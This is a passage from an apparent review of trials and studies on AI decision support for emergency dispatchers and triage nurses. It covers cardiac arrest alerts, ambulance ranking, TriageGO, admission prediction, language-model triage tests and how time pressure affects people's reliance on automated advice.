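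Dispatchers did not know when the model was down or when the program was hiding an alert. If some of them came to take a clear screen as a sign that the patient was not in arrest, hiding alerts may have made them worse at recognising arrests than if they had never had the system. The trial would then overstate the benefit of alerts. It could also understate the benefit, because the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them.

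Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues later had trained auditors examine the model's errors in almost the same set of calls (*When the machine is wrong*, 2023). Among the arrests the model missed, the caller had described a completely different condition in 31%, the patient was reportedly breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Most of these problems would mislead a dispatcher too. Hildt writes that dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. An alarm based on the caller's words is therefore a poor safeguard when those words are misleading, and the dispatcher has to find another clue or ask a better question.

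Some false alarms were easier to dismiss than others. In 28% of them, the caller had said that the patient was unconscious, so the patient may well have needed an ambulance urgently even without being in cardiac arrest. In another 13%, the patient had irreversible signs of death, and a dispatcher who hears such signs described can reject the alert at once. But removing that 13% would have raised the positive predictive value only from about 18% to 20%.

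### A ranking when an ambulance becomes free

The Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, gave dispatchers a narrower task. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied adults waiting for a non-emergency ambulance in Uppsala and Västmanland. A nurse had already assessed each patient and decided that they needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The two regions have about half a million inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak hours. They usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so the patients in the trial were the most likely to have to wait.

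When an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting, the ambulance dispatcher could select them on the screen and press a button to compare them. The server then randomized whether to show the result. If the result was shown, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score, red if the model was confident and orange if not. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

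The model succeeds the Uppsala risk scores of 2019, which underrated patients who mainly needed help from the crew. It uses 2,367 inputs, including words and word pairs from the nurses' notes, to predict four outcomes, and it combines the predictions into one score. An abnormal first assessment by the crew counts for half of the score, and an urgent journey to hospital counts for a quarter. Treatment by the crew and a combined measure of hospital admission or death make up the rest.

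Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first available ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS. They calculated the score from the first vital signs the crew measured, or from hospital measurements if those were missing. Ties counted as correct. The analysis covered 1,245 decisions, 585 without advice and 660 with it.

| | Ranking hidden | Ranking shown |
|---|---|---|
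| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Ambulance went to the model's choice | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median total wait for dispatch, patient chosen first | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |

The odds ratio for a correct decision with the ranking versus without it was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points without the ranking and by 12.6 points with it. The ranking almost doubled their margin over chance, but it improved only about one decision in 17.

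It is harder to say whether patients were better off. The patient who went first had a NEWS averaging 0.62 points higher than the others without the ranking and 1.08 points higher with it. The groups differed by less than half a point on a 20-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant in a separate test. These patients were not very ill on average, with scores of about 3. The trial did not test whether the ranking prevented deaths or complications. It would have had to be far larger to do so, because so few patients were in serious danger.

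Dispatchers sent the ambulance 106 seconds sooner when they saw the ranking, which cut the time they took by more than half, probably because they needed less discussion. That saving makes little difference to a patient who has already waited half an hour, but it may matter more to the dispatcher, who has other calls to deal with. Spangler and colleagues had not planned to analyse dispatch times, so this result needs confirmation.

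### What happened when staff rejected the ranking

The 80.9% agreement rate overstates the ranking's influence, because dispatchers picked the same patient as the model 54.0% of the time even when they couldn't see its choice. If nobody moved away from the model's choice after seeing it, the ranking changed about 27% of all decisions, or about 58% of those where dispatchers would otherwise have disagreed with the model.

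Spangler and colleagues also calculated how often the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient if staff had always followed the ranking. The answer was 72.2%, compared with the 68.3% they actually achieved. From these figures we can work out how good the rejections were:

- Staff followed the ranking in 80.9% of decisions. Full compliance would have changed nothing there.
- The whole gain of 3.9 points (72.2 − 68.3) must therefore come from the other 19.1%.
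- 3.9 / 19.1 is about 0.20, so in the decisions where staff rejected the ranking, the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

Staff rejected the ranking about 126 times. Some of these rejections were right, but more were wrong, so following the ranking would have produced a net gain of about 26 correct choices.

Staff also do not seem to have picked out the worst recommendations to reject. When the ranking was visible, they chose the model's patient 26.9 percentage points more often, and the share of correct decisions rose by 5.8 points. Each additional time staff followed the model, accuracy therefore improved by about 22 points (5.8 / 26.9), nearly the same as the 20 points lost on each rejection. If staff had been good at spotting the model's mistakes, they would have lost much less by rejecting its recommendations.

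They also accepted a good deal of wrong advice. The model's choice was wrong in 27.8% of decisions, but staff rejected it in only 19.1%. Even if every rejection had been justified, they would have followed wrong advice in 8.7% of decisions, and the true figure must be higher.

The model was clearly more accurate when its confidence was high, so the red and orange marks should have helped staff decide when to rely on it. But staff followed it almost equally often whether its confidence was high or low. In the table below, the first row and the last two are approximate figures calculated from the published percentages.

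| | Confident (red) | Less confident (orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 43% | 57% |
| Model's choice correct | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Staff followed the model | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Times staff rejected the model | 52 | 74 |
| Net correct decisions lost by rejecting it | 23 | 3 |

The last row comes from another of Spangler and colleagues' calculations. If staff had always followed the confident recommendations and otherwise decided as they did, 71.8% of decisions would have been correct, almost as many as with full compliance. Nearly all the harm from rejecting the ranking therefore came from rejecting confident recommendations. When staff overruled less confident ones, they were right about as often as the model would have been. The numbers are small, but on this evidence a service could keep most of the benefit by questioning staff only when they reject a confident recommendation.

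It is not clear why the colours had so little influence. Dispatchers may have thought red meant a sicker patient, as it does in many triage systems, rather than a more certain model. They may also have made their decisions by talking with the nurses and paid little attention to the colour. Amann and colleagues had listed the lack of a confidence level as a possible reason for distrust in Copenhagen, but the Swedish result shows that adding one does not necessarily make staff use advice more selectively.

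### How much weight can the Swedish figures bear?

The estimate of 20 points comes from an analysis that Spangler and colleagues added after the trial. It is based on only about 126 rejections, so from sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from a few points to nearly 40. The calculation also assumes that NEWS identifies the patient who should have received an ambulance first. A patient with a stroke or a broken hip can have a low score and still need an ambulance sooner than someone with a fever. If a nurse persuaded the dispatcher to send the ambulance to the lower-scoring patient, the trial would have counted a sensible override as a mistake.

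Spangler and colleagues' argument that NEWS allows a fair comparison with human judgement is only partly convincing. They chose it partly because the model was not trained to predict it, but they had set the weights of the four predictions so that the combined score would behave like NEWS. Compared with dispatchers, the model also tended to favour older patients with general complaints and patients with breathing difficulty or infection. Breathing and temperature both count towards NEWS, so this measure may suit the model better than the dispatchers, who had to consider everything they knew about a patient. The ranking also improved decisions on the combined outcomes, from 63.0% to 69.6% correct at the first site, but the model had been trained to predict those outcomes.

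The main result is fragile too. About 12% of the crews' vital signs were missing, and hospital records filled only some of the gaps, so the researchers estimated the rest with a method that uses random numbers. They warn that changing the random number generator's starting point can change whether the result is statistically significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 decisions because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Neither p = 0.047 nor a slightly higher value would settle whether there was a benefit, but the most likely effect is a modest improvement.

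Some dispatchers may have tried to get around the randomisation. If the ranking did not appear, they could add another patient and press the button again, and the software would not always recognise this as a repeat. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance left before the same patients were compared again, and 200 of those had started in the group without advice. The repeats suggest that dispatchers wanted the advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for Copenhagen.

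Staff may have become less likely to follow the ranking over time. The odds that they followed it fell by about 2% a month, which Spangler and colleagues treat as no evidence of change because the p-value was 0.07. If the decline was real, compliance would have dropped from roughly 87% to 73% over nearly four years. A service that introduced such a tool would need to keep measuring compliance after the first few months.

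### Why the alarm and the ranking had different effects

| | Copenhagen alarm | Swedish ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What brings up the advice | The model suspects an arrest | The dispatcher presses a button |
| What the dispatcher is doing | Talking to a caller | Choosing who gets the next ambulance |
| What happens if the dispatcher ignores it | The call continues as before | The dispatcher still has to choose a patient |
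| What wrong advice costs if followed | An unnecessary full response | A longer wait for a sicker patient |
| Staff reached the model's answer, advice hidden | 90.5% of confirmed arrests | 54.0% of decisions |
| Staff reached the model's answer, advice shown | 93.1% of confirmed arrests | 80.9% of decisions |

An alarm interrupts a dispatcher who is listening to a frightened caller and has probably formed an opinion about the patient. The dispatcher suddenly has to consider whether that opinion is wrong, and ignoring the alert takes no effort. In Sweden, the dispatcher had to choose someone, and had stopped to do so and asked for help. The advice arrived when it was easiest to use, and there was time to discuss it with a nurse.

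The ranking was also statistically easier than detecting arrests. A useful alarm requires a model to pick out about seven arrests in every thousand calls, while ranking two waiting patients only requires it to tell which is probably sicker. One of them nearly always is, so the rarity of serious illness matters much less, and a model of modest accuracy can give advice that is right more often than not.

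Dispatchers can discover a false alarm much more easily than a wrong ranking. After a false alarm, the caller may say within seconds that the patient is talking, or the crew may report it a few minutes later. To discover a wrong ranking, somebody would have to compare the vital signs of two patients whom different crews had examined, and a busy dispatcher has no reason to do that. Copenhagen's dispatchers could easily learn that most alerts were wrong, while Sweden's had little chance to learn that more than a quarter of the rankings were. The greater compliance in Sweden therefore doesn't show that dispatchers there had a better sense of how far to trust the model.

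The Swedish figures also cover only decisions for which dispatchers requested a comparison. They submitted 4,207 patients for ranking, while 12,650 patients who met the basic criteria waited more than half an hour during the trial. In some of the other cases, the choice was probably obvious or depended on where the ambulance was. People who ask for advice are more likely to take it, so compliance might have been lower if the ranking had appeared automatically.

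The trials differed in too many ways to show how much of the contrast comes from the form of the advice. The Swedish dispatchers had more room to improve, and they were choosing who got an ambulance that would have gone to somebody anyway. A fair test would present the same model's output in both forms to staff doing the same job. A newer model might also do better. One that raised half as many false alarms would reduce the number of unnecessary responses in Copenhagen from 28 to about 14 for each additional arrest detected.

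Even so, a service can't replace alarms with advice that dispatchers must request. A dispatcher who thinks that a patient has fainted has no reason to ask the AI about cardiac arrest. The Copenhagen model could have identified 54 more arrests, all of which dispatchers had failed to recognise, and only an unrequested alert could have brought them to the dispatchers' attention in time.

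## Do triage nurses and AI do better together in the emergency department?

Triage nurses can see their patients, so they should have more to add to a model's advice than dispatchers do. Few studies have tested this directly. In the largest, triage improved after nurses began receiving AI recommendations. In a randomised Dutch trial, doctors saw an accurate risk score and changed almost nothing. Most other studies, including nearly all those of language models, scored the AI and the staff separately on the same patients. They show which was more accurate, but not what happens when a nurse decides after reading the AI's answer.

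### TriageGO in three departments

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageGO, software that recommends one of five triage levels, with 1 the most urgent. It estimates the patient's chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission from their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds with a short explanation in plain language, and the nurse can choose a different level.

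In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) tested nurses using TriageGO rather than the tool alone. They compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system, in the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool. The shares of patients at each triage level come from Levin and colleagues, who later used the same visits to study costs.

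| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing critical care whom triage recognised | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median time to the first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The share of critically ill patients whom triage missed fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%. Nurses put about 22,700 patients in the top two levels in each period, so the improvement did not come from greater caution. They also moved many patients out of level 3, where waits are usually long, and into levels where patients can often be treated quickly without a bed.

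A before-and-after study can't show how much of this was due to the tool. The first department introduced it in May 2021, so its "before" period was probably the pandemic winter and its "after" period the following summer and autumn. The departments also had about 7,800 more visits afterwards. These could explain part of the growth in the lower levels if most of the extra patients had minor problems, but not all of it, because those levels grew by about 12,400 patients. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the periods may remain.

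The tool's maker paid for the study. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which Danaher owns. The university, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties. Hinson also co-wrote the original study. An independent trial that randomised patients would therefore be especially valuable.

### Should nurses agree with the tool more often?

Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did better than the tool would have done alone, while nurses who often disagreed did worse. But nobody assigned nurses at random to agree or disagree, and skilled nurses may agree more often because they and the tool are both usually right. The finding therefore doesn't establish that nurses who often disagree should defer to the tool more.

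The same pattern can appear even if no nurse sees the tool's output. Suppose there are only two triage levels, and the tool picks the right one for 80% of patients, nurse A for 90% and nurse B for 60%, with unrelated mistakes. Nurse A matches the tool in 74% of cases, because both are right in 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2% (0.1 × 0.2). Nurse B matches it in only 56%. Nurse A, who agrees with the tool more often, is more accurate than the tool, and nurse B is less accurate, although the tool influenced neither of them.

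If both nurses had to follow the tool, B would improve from 60% to 80%, but A would fall from 90% to 80%. A compliance target could therefore harm the best nurses' patients. The mix of patients may matter too, because a nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles has easier decisions and will probably both agree with the tool more and make fewer mistakes. To find out whether the advice itself helps, a department could hide it for a random half of each nurse's patients, as the dispatch trials hid theirs.

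### Adding the nurse's prediction to a model

In September and October 2024, triage nurses in New York's Mount Sinai Health System also had to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the nurses' predictions for 46,912 visits with those of a model trained on earlier visits. The study tested the nurses and the model separately. The table shows the model's results when an estimated chance of at least 30% counted as a prediction of admission.

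| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the hospitals admitted only 19% of these patients. Predicting that every patient would go home would have been right 81% of the time. The model did better than the nurses on all the other figures, which are more useful. It identified about 540 more of the 9,123 admissions, with about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

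Nover and colleagues then counted the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's prediction, this time with a cut-off of 50%. Accuracy was 86.2% with the nurse's vote and 86.7% without it. They concluded that the nurses' predictions added nothing, but a vote is a crude way to combine the two. A nurse's "yes" counts the same whether the model puts the chance of admission at 5% or 45%, and whether the nurse is certain or guessing. A better method would use the nurse's answer to adjust the model's estimate, and would adjust it more when the nurse is sure.

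A nurse's certainty does seem to matter. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron, Ireland and colleagues, *Predicting admission at triage*, in which a simple score predicted admission better than nurses did overall, but confident nurses did better than the score. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the score unless the nurse was certain it was wrong.

The Mount Sinai model also contained much of the nurses' judgement, because its inputs included the nurse's written notes and chosen triage level, which was one of the three strongest individual predictors. The study therefore shows that a yes-or-no prediction adds little once a nurse has assessed the patient and recorded the findings, but not that the model could work without the nurse's assessment. Admission is also not the same as urgency, which is why the Uppsala risk scores tended to underrate severe allergic reactions.

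### A good score that changed one plan in 644

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, tested giving doctors a risk score called RISKINDEX, which uses age, sex and blood tests to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus the score. Doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan.

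RISKINDEX predicted deaths within 31 days with a concordance of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' intuition, measured by three questions, and 0.65 to 0.75 for NEWS and two other standard scores. Yet doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose RISKINDEX score they saw. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 1%.

The score was higher than the doctors expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, so roughly 330 scores surprised them. Agreement with their own judgement therefore doesn't explain why they ignored it. But a high risk of death doesn't determine what a doctor should do. The patient may already be getting the right treatment, or may be dying of an illness that no treatment will cure. The doctor had also seen the same blood results and settled on a plan by the time the score appeared.

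We can't tell from this trial whether acting on the score would save lives. Forty-five patients died in each group, but both groups received practically the same treatment, so we would expect similar numbers of deaths. The result may also not apply to triage nurses. RISKINDEX requires at least four laboratory results, which nobody has when the patient arrives, and the doctors in Maastricht were deciding on treatment, not on who should be seen first.

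A project by Harvard University and the Mayo Clinic gave staff a clear instruction instead of a score. Healthcare Innovation's *Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding* describes how researchers built a model to predict who would need a bed in the emergency department, then turned the results into a simple decision tree that staff could apply without new software. In a field trial of 11,015 patients in Arizona, stays were 11 minutes (4.2%) shorter with the protocol, according to HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026). This was another before-and-after comparison, and its main measure was speed.

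### Language models on written cases

The strongest test of a language model against triage nurses in 2026 is *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), from a hospital in Hong Kong. It tested the model DeepSeek-V3 on the nurses' notes from 236 past visits. One version used retrieval, meaning the software first looked up relevant passages in the local triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 other visits, then passed them to the model. The model worked alone, and no patient's care depended on it.

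Wong and Wong had outcomes for 226 of the patients. Thirteen had a life-threatening illness, 117 needed substantial treatment or admission, and 96 had milder problems. A "harm index" added 5 points for each life-threatening case triaged to either of the two lowest of five categories, 2 points for each patient in the second group triaged that low, and 1 point for each mild case triaged to any of the top three.

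| | Nurses | Model with retrieval | Model without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, priority too low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed treatment or admission, priority too low | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Mild problem, priority too high | 18 | 19 | 30 |
| Total points | 44 | 31 | 46 |
| Points per 100 patients | 19.5 | 13.7 | 20.4 |

The model with retrieval did best, but its lead over the nurses on this index could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The results also depend heavily on the index's weights. With 2 points for undertriage, the nurses narrowly beat the model without retrieval, but above 2.4 points they would lose to it. Most people would consider undertriage more than 2.4 times as bad as overtriage. At 30 points, the totals would be 408 for the nurses, 270 for the model without retrieval and 199 for the model with it.

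We can also work out from the published test results how far the mistakes overlapped. The nurses undertriaged 13 patients. The model with retrieval caught 7 of them and missed the other 6, and it missed no one else. On this sample, the nurses' categories would therefore not have helped the model find any more patients who needed treatment or admission. Among the mild cases, the nurses and the model both overtriaged 11, the nurses alone overtriaged 7, and the model alone overtriaged 8.

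Wong and Wong propose that the software raise an alert only when its category suggests that the nurse may have missed something, and that a senior nurse then take a second look. Raising an alert whenever the nurse chose one of the two lowest categories and the model chose a higher one would have produced 15 alerts, 7 of them correct. That is a far higher share than in Copenhagen, where only 3.4% of the alerts that contradicted a dispatcher were correct, though cardiac arrest is also much rarer than needing treatment or admission. At this hospital, which has about 110,000 visits a year, the rule would produce roughly 20 alerts a day. The software took about a minute per case, which is fast enough for a patient who has just joined a queue. Nobody has yet tested whether senior nurses would act on the right alerts.

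*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the comparison with doctors that attracted most attention, tested diagnosis, not triage priority. The Harvard-led study used the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available at triage, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors. By admission, when more information was available, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk from 12 percentage points to 3.

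This study again tested the model alone, and the doctors also had only the text. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. A nurse can give a breathless patient a high priority without knowing whether the cause is a blood clot or an infection. However, o1 dates from December 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

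Brodeur and colleagues also list earlier scores for doctors who could consult a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 for six written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors with ordinary references 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On five other cases, about how to manage a patient, the scores were 41%, 34% and 42%, in the same order. GPT-4 therefore helped doctors little with diagnosis and more with management, but doctors using it did not outscore GPT-4 alone on either test. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and both tests used small sets of written cases, with no patient for the doctor to look at.

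Language models can also be badly wrong when the text they receive is misleading. ChatGPT Health, a tool for the public, undertriaged 52% of emergencies in a structured test summarised in Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. Its advice became much less urgent when the case description played down the symptoms. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models also stick to the patient's first complaint and make too little use of what emerges later. By contrast, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool designed for physicians tended to be too cautious. All of these tests used models alone. A human check on a language model has most to offer when the description is reassuring but the nurse can see that the patient is struggling.

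### When a nurse adds information, and when only noise

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance of serious illness, and 5 of them are seriously ill. Suppose also that undertriage is nine times as bad as overtriage, so a patient should get high priority if the chance is above 10%. The model alone would leave all 100 at low priority.

In the first department, the nurse notices that 14 of the patients look grey and sweaty, which the model cannot detect. Four of the 14 (29%) are seriously ill, so the nurse is right to raise their priority. In the second department, the nurse raises the priority of 14 patients because their pulse is rather fast. The model already gives pulse the correct weight, so these patients are no more likely to be seriously ill than the rest, and on average only 0.7 of them are.

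| | Model alone | Nurse sees a new sign | Nurse counts the pulse again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients raised | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Seriously ill patients raised | 0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Unnecessary upgrades | 0 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Seriously ill patients left at low priority | 5 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Total cost, in overtriages | 45 | 19 | 52 |

Both nurses overrule the model equally often and may feel equally sure. Compared with having no one check the model, one nurse reduces the harm from errors by more than half and the other increases it.

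A nurse with no new information can still help if the model gives some of its data the wrong weight, as the Taiwanese software did with toddlers' fast pulses. Combining two assessments of the same data can also improve on one if their random mistakes partly cancel out, but only if the less accurate assessment gets less weight. When both assessments make the same mistakes, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization* (2026) found that agreement between two language models was reliable for patients who could look after themselves, but not for those who needed an urgent review by a clinician.

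Nurses can also contribute what they see without overruling the model. If the nurse in the first department types "grey and sweaty" into the notes, and the model uses the notes well, its estimate for those patients should rise from 5% to about 29%. A nurse who then raises the priority further because the patient looks grey is counting the same sign twice. Whether to overrule the model therefore depends on its inputs. A grey face is a good reason to overrule TriageGO, which doesn't use the nurse's notes, but a much weaker reason to overrule a model that does, like Mount Sinai's, if the nurse has already written it down.

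## What can a person check in the seconds available?

It takes a nurse a moment to notice that a patient looks grey, or a dispatcher who doubts an alert to ask the caller another question. A service can therefore expect its staff to check more when the patient can wait longer.

### A time budget

The time left for checking is the delay the patient can tolerate, minus the time staff need to deal with the recommendation at all:

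time to spare = tolerable delay − (time to notice + read + judge + act)

If nothing is left, staff can still accept or reject the recommendation on what they already know, but they can't find out anything new.

Any delay in a suspected cardiac arrest does some harm, so this section uses the American Heart Association's benchmarks of 90 seconds to recognition and 150 seconds to the first chest compression as the limits on delay. In Copenhagen, a typical alert came about 80 seconds into the call, which leaves 10 seconds before the first benchmark. Suppose the dispatcher takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 1 to read it, 2 to compare it with what the caller has said and 2 to click. The remaining 3 seconds are probably too few to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which might take 15.

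The dispatcher has time to ask the question if they send the ambulance first. The crew can turn back if the caller says the patient is talking. Only the chest compressions have to wait for the answer, and at 87 seconds into the call, 63 seconds remain before the 150-second benchmark. The question takes 15 seconds, which leaves 48 to get the patient flat on the floor and explain what to do. If the alert came 12 seconds earlier, the dispatcher could ask before sending the ambulance, but a model usually makes more mistakes when it has less of the call to analyze.

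Staff have far more time when a low-priority patient can safely wait another ten minutes. A busy dispatcher might take two minutes to notice that the software proposes a new order, one to read the records, one to judge the proposal and half a minute to reassign the ambulance. (In the Swedish ranking trial, dispatchers took one and a half to three and a half minutes to make a similar choice.) That leaves five and a half minutes, enough to ring the patient back. The times in this table are rough assumptions too.

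| Check | Time needed | Suspected arrest | Low-priority queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the alert with what the caller has just said | 2 seconds | Fits | Fits |
| Ask again about consciousness and breathing | 15 seconds | Fits once an ambulance is on its way | Fits |
| Read the notes and earlier answers | 1 minute | Too slow | Fits |
| Ring the patient back | 4 minutes | Too slow | Fits |
| Have a clinician reassess the patient | 10 minutes | Too slow | Fits only if the patient can wait longer |

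Staff may not have time to check every patient, even when each patient could wait long enough for a check. If 12 patients can each wait ten minutes and a clinician spends four minutes on each call, the clinician will reach the last patient after 44 minutes. The clinician therefore has to choose whom to ring, which is itself a form of triage.

### What people do with advice when they are short of time

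*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure with logic puzzles. People recruited online played doctors to sick aliens and used a list of symptoms and rules to work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, some had a mixture of the two and some never saw any.

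In the second of two experiments, with 316 participants, about half worked under time pressure. One timer counted down the 20-minute session and another allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. Choosing the best medicine earned a full point, and choosing the workable one earned half a point.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% |
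| Score, advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% |
| Time per puzzle, advice shown with the puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, advice shown after a first answer | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Inferior or wrong advice followed, shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Inferior or wrong advice followed, shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% |

Advice shown with the puzzle raised scores by 11 points without time pressure and 23 points with it, even though time pressure increased the share of bad advice that participants followed from 41% to 59%. Only 40% of the advice was bad, so this increase amounted to about 7 puzzles in every 100, and half of the bad advice still earned half a point. A triage service might judge this trade-off differently, because seriously undertriaging a patient is far worse than losing half a point.

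Making hurried participants answer before seeing advice reduced the share of bad advice they followed by 15 percentage points. It added 14 seconds per puzzle and raised the score by only 2 points, a gain that could be due to chance. That delay would be too long during a cardiac arrest but would hardly matter in a queue. People who often follow bad advice may benefit more than others. Participants who followed a lot of it early in the session tended to keep doing so, and in an exploratory analysis, answering first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%.

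In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast without one, which suggests that hurrying becomes a habit. If dispatchers do the same, someone who moves from emergency calls to a slow queue may not use the extra time. But the participants were members of the public solving puzzles with all the information on the screen, and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

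Specialists also lean on advice more when hurried. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), participants' reliance on the AI averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

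Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of the 25% line, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, moved to the wrong side with the AI. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it, but these estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without.

The AI moved participants from the wrong side to the correct one only 29 times. It brought their estimates closer to the truth on average but did not improve their yes-or-no decisions, which are the kind triage depends on. The difference between 38 and 29 could be chance, though, and because nobody repeated the task without AI, we can't tell how many participants would have changed their minds anyway.

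*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their minds in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look. The system raised their average accuracy from 65% to 79%, but they would have reached 92% by always agreeing with it.

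Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's answer in 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The faces had already vanished, so participants had nothing to check the answer against. A dispatcher who wants to check an alert against something the caller said a minute ago has the same problem unless the words are still on the screen. The system made only two errors at each speed, too few to show whether hurried participants accepted more of them.

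Time pressure may also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. If triage staff react the same way, hurrying them will add more undertriage than overtriage. Participants in the study were slightly less accurate with automated help (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

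*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools "robust". Rosbach and colleagues consider it mixed, and cite one experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The results may depend on which stage of the decision is rushed. Hua and colleagues found that people relied on the system more when they had little time to form an opinion but unlimited time to reconsider it. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider.

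Under time pressure, people may rely on a machine unless they have already formed a view that they have no time to revise. Copenhagen dispatchers had usually formed a view by the time they saw an alert, which would help explain why the alerts had so little effect. A triage nurse who sees a proposed level before questioning the patient is probably more likely to copy it.

### Why false alarms and explanations use up the time

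People learn from experience whether an alert is worth checking. In Copenhagen, only 3.4% of the alerts that contradicted the dispatcher were correct. At that rate, a dispatcher who followed up 20 of them would have an even chance of finding all 20 false. Each one would have taken time and perhaps annoyed a frightened caller, so ignoring the next one would seem sensible. This is often called the cry-wolf effect.

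The habit of ignoring alerts is hard to undo because dispatchers seldom find out whether an alert they ignored was right. They may keep ignoring alerts even after the model has improved. A service can counter this by telling dispatchers how the cases turned out, including the cardiac arrests they missed after dismissing an alert.

Hiding alerts about cardiac arrests that the dispatcher has already recognised would leave fewer alerts to check, but nearly all of those would be false, and dispatchers might trust the system even less.

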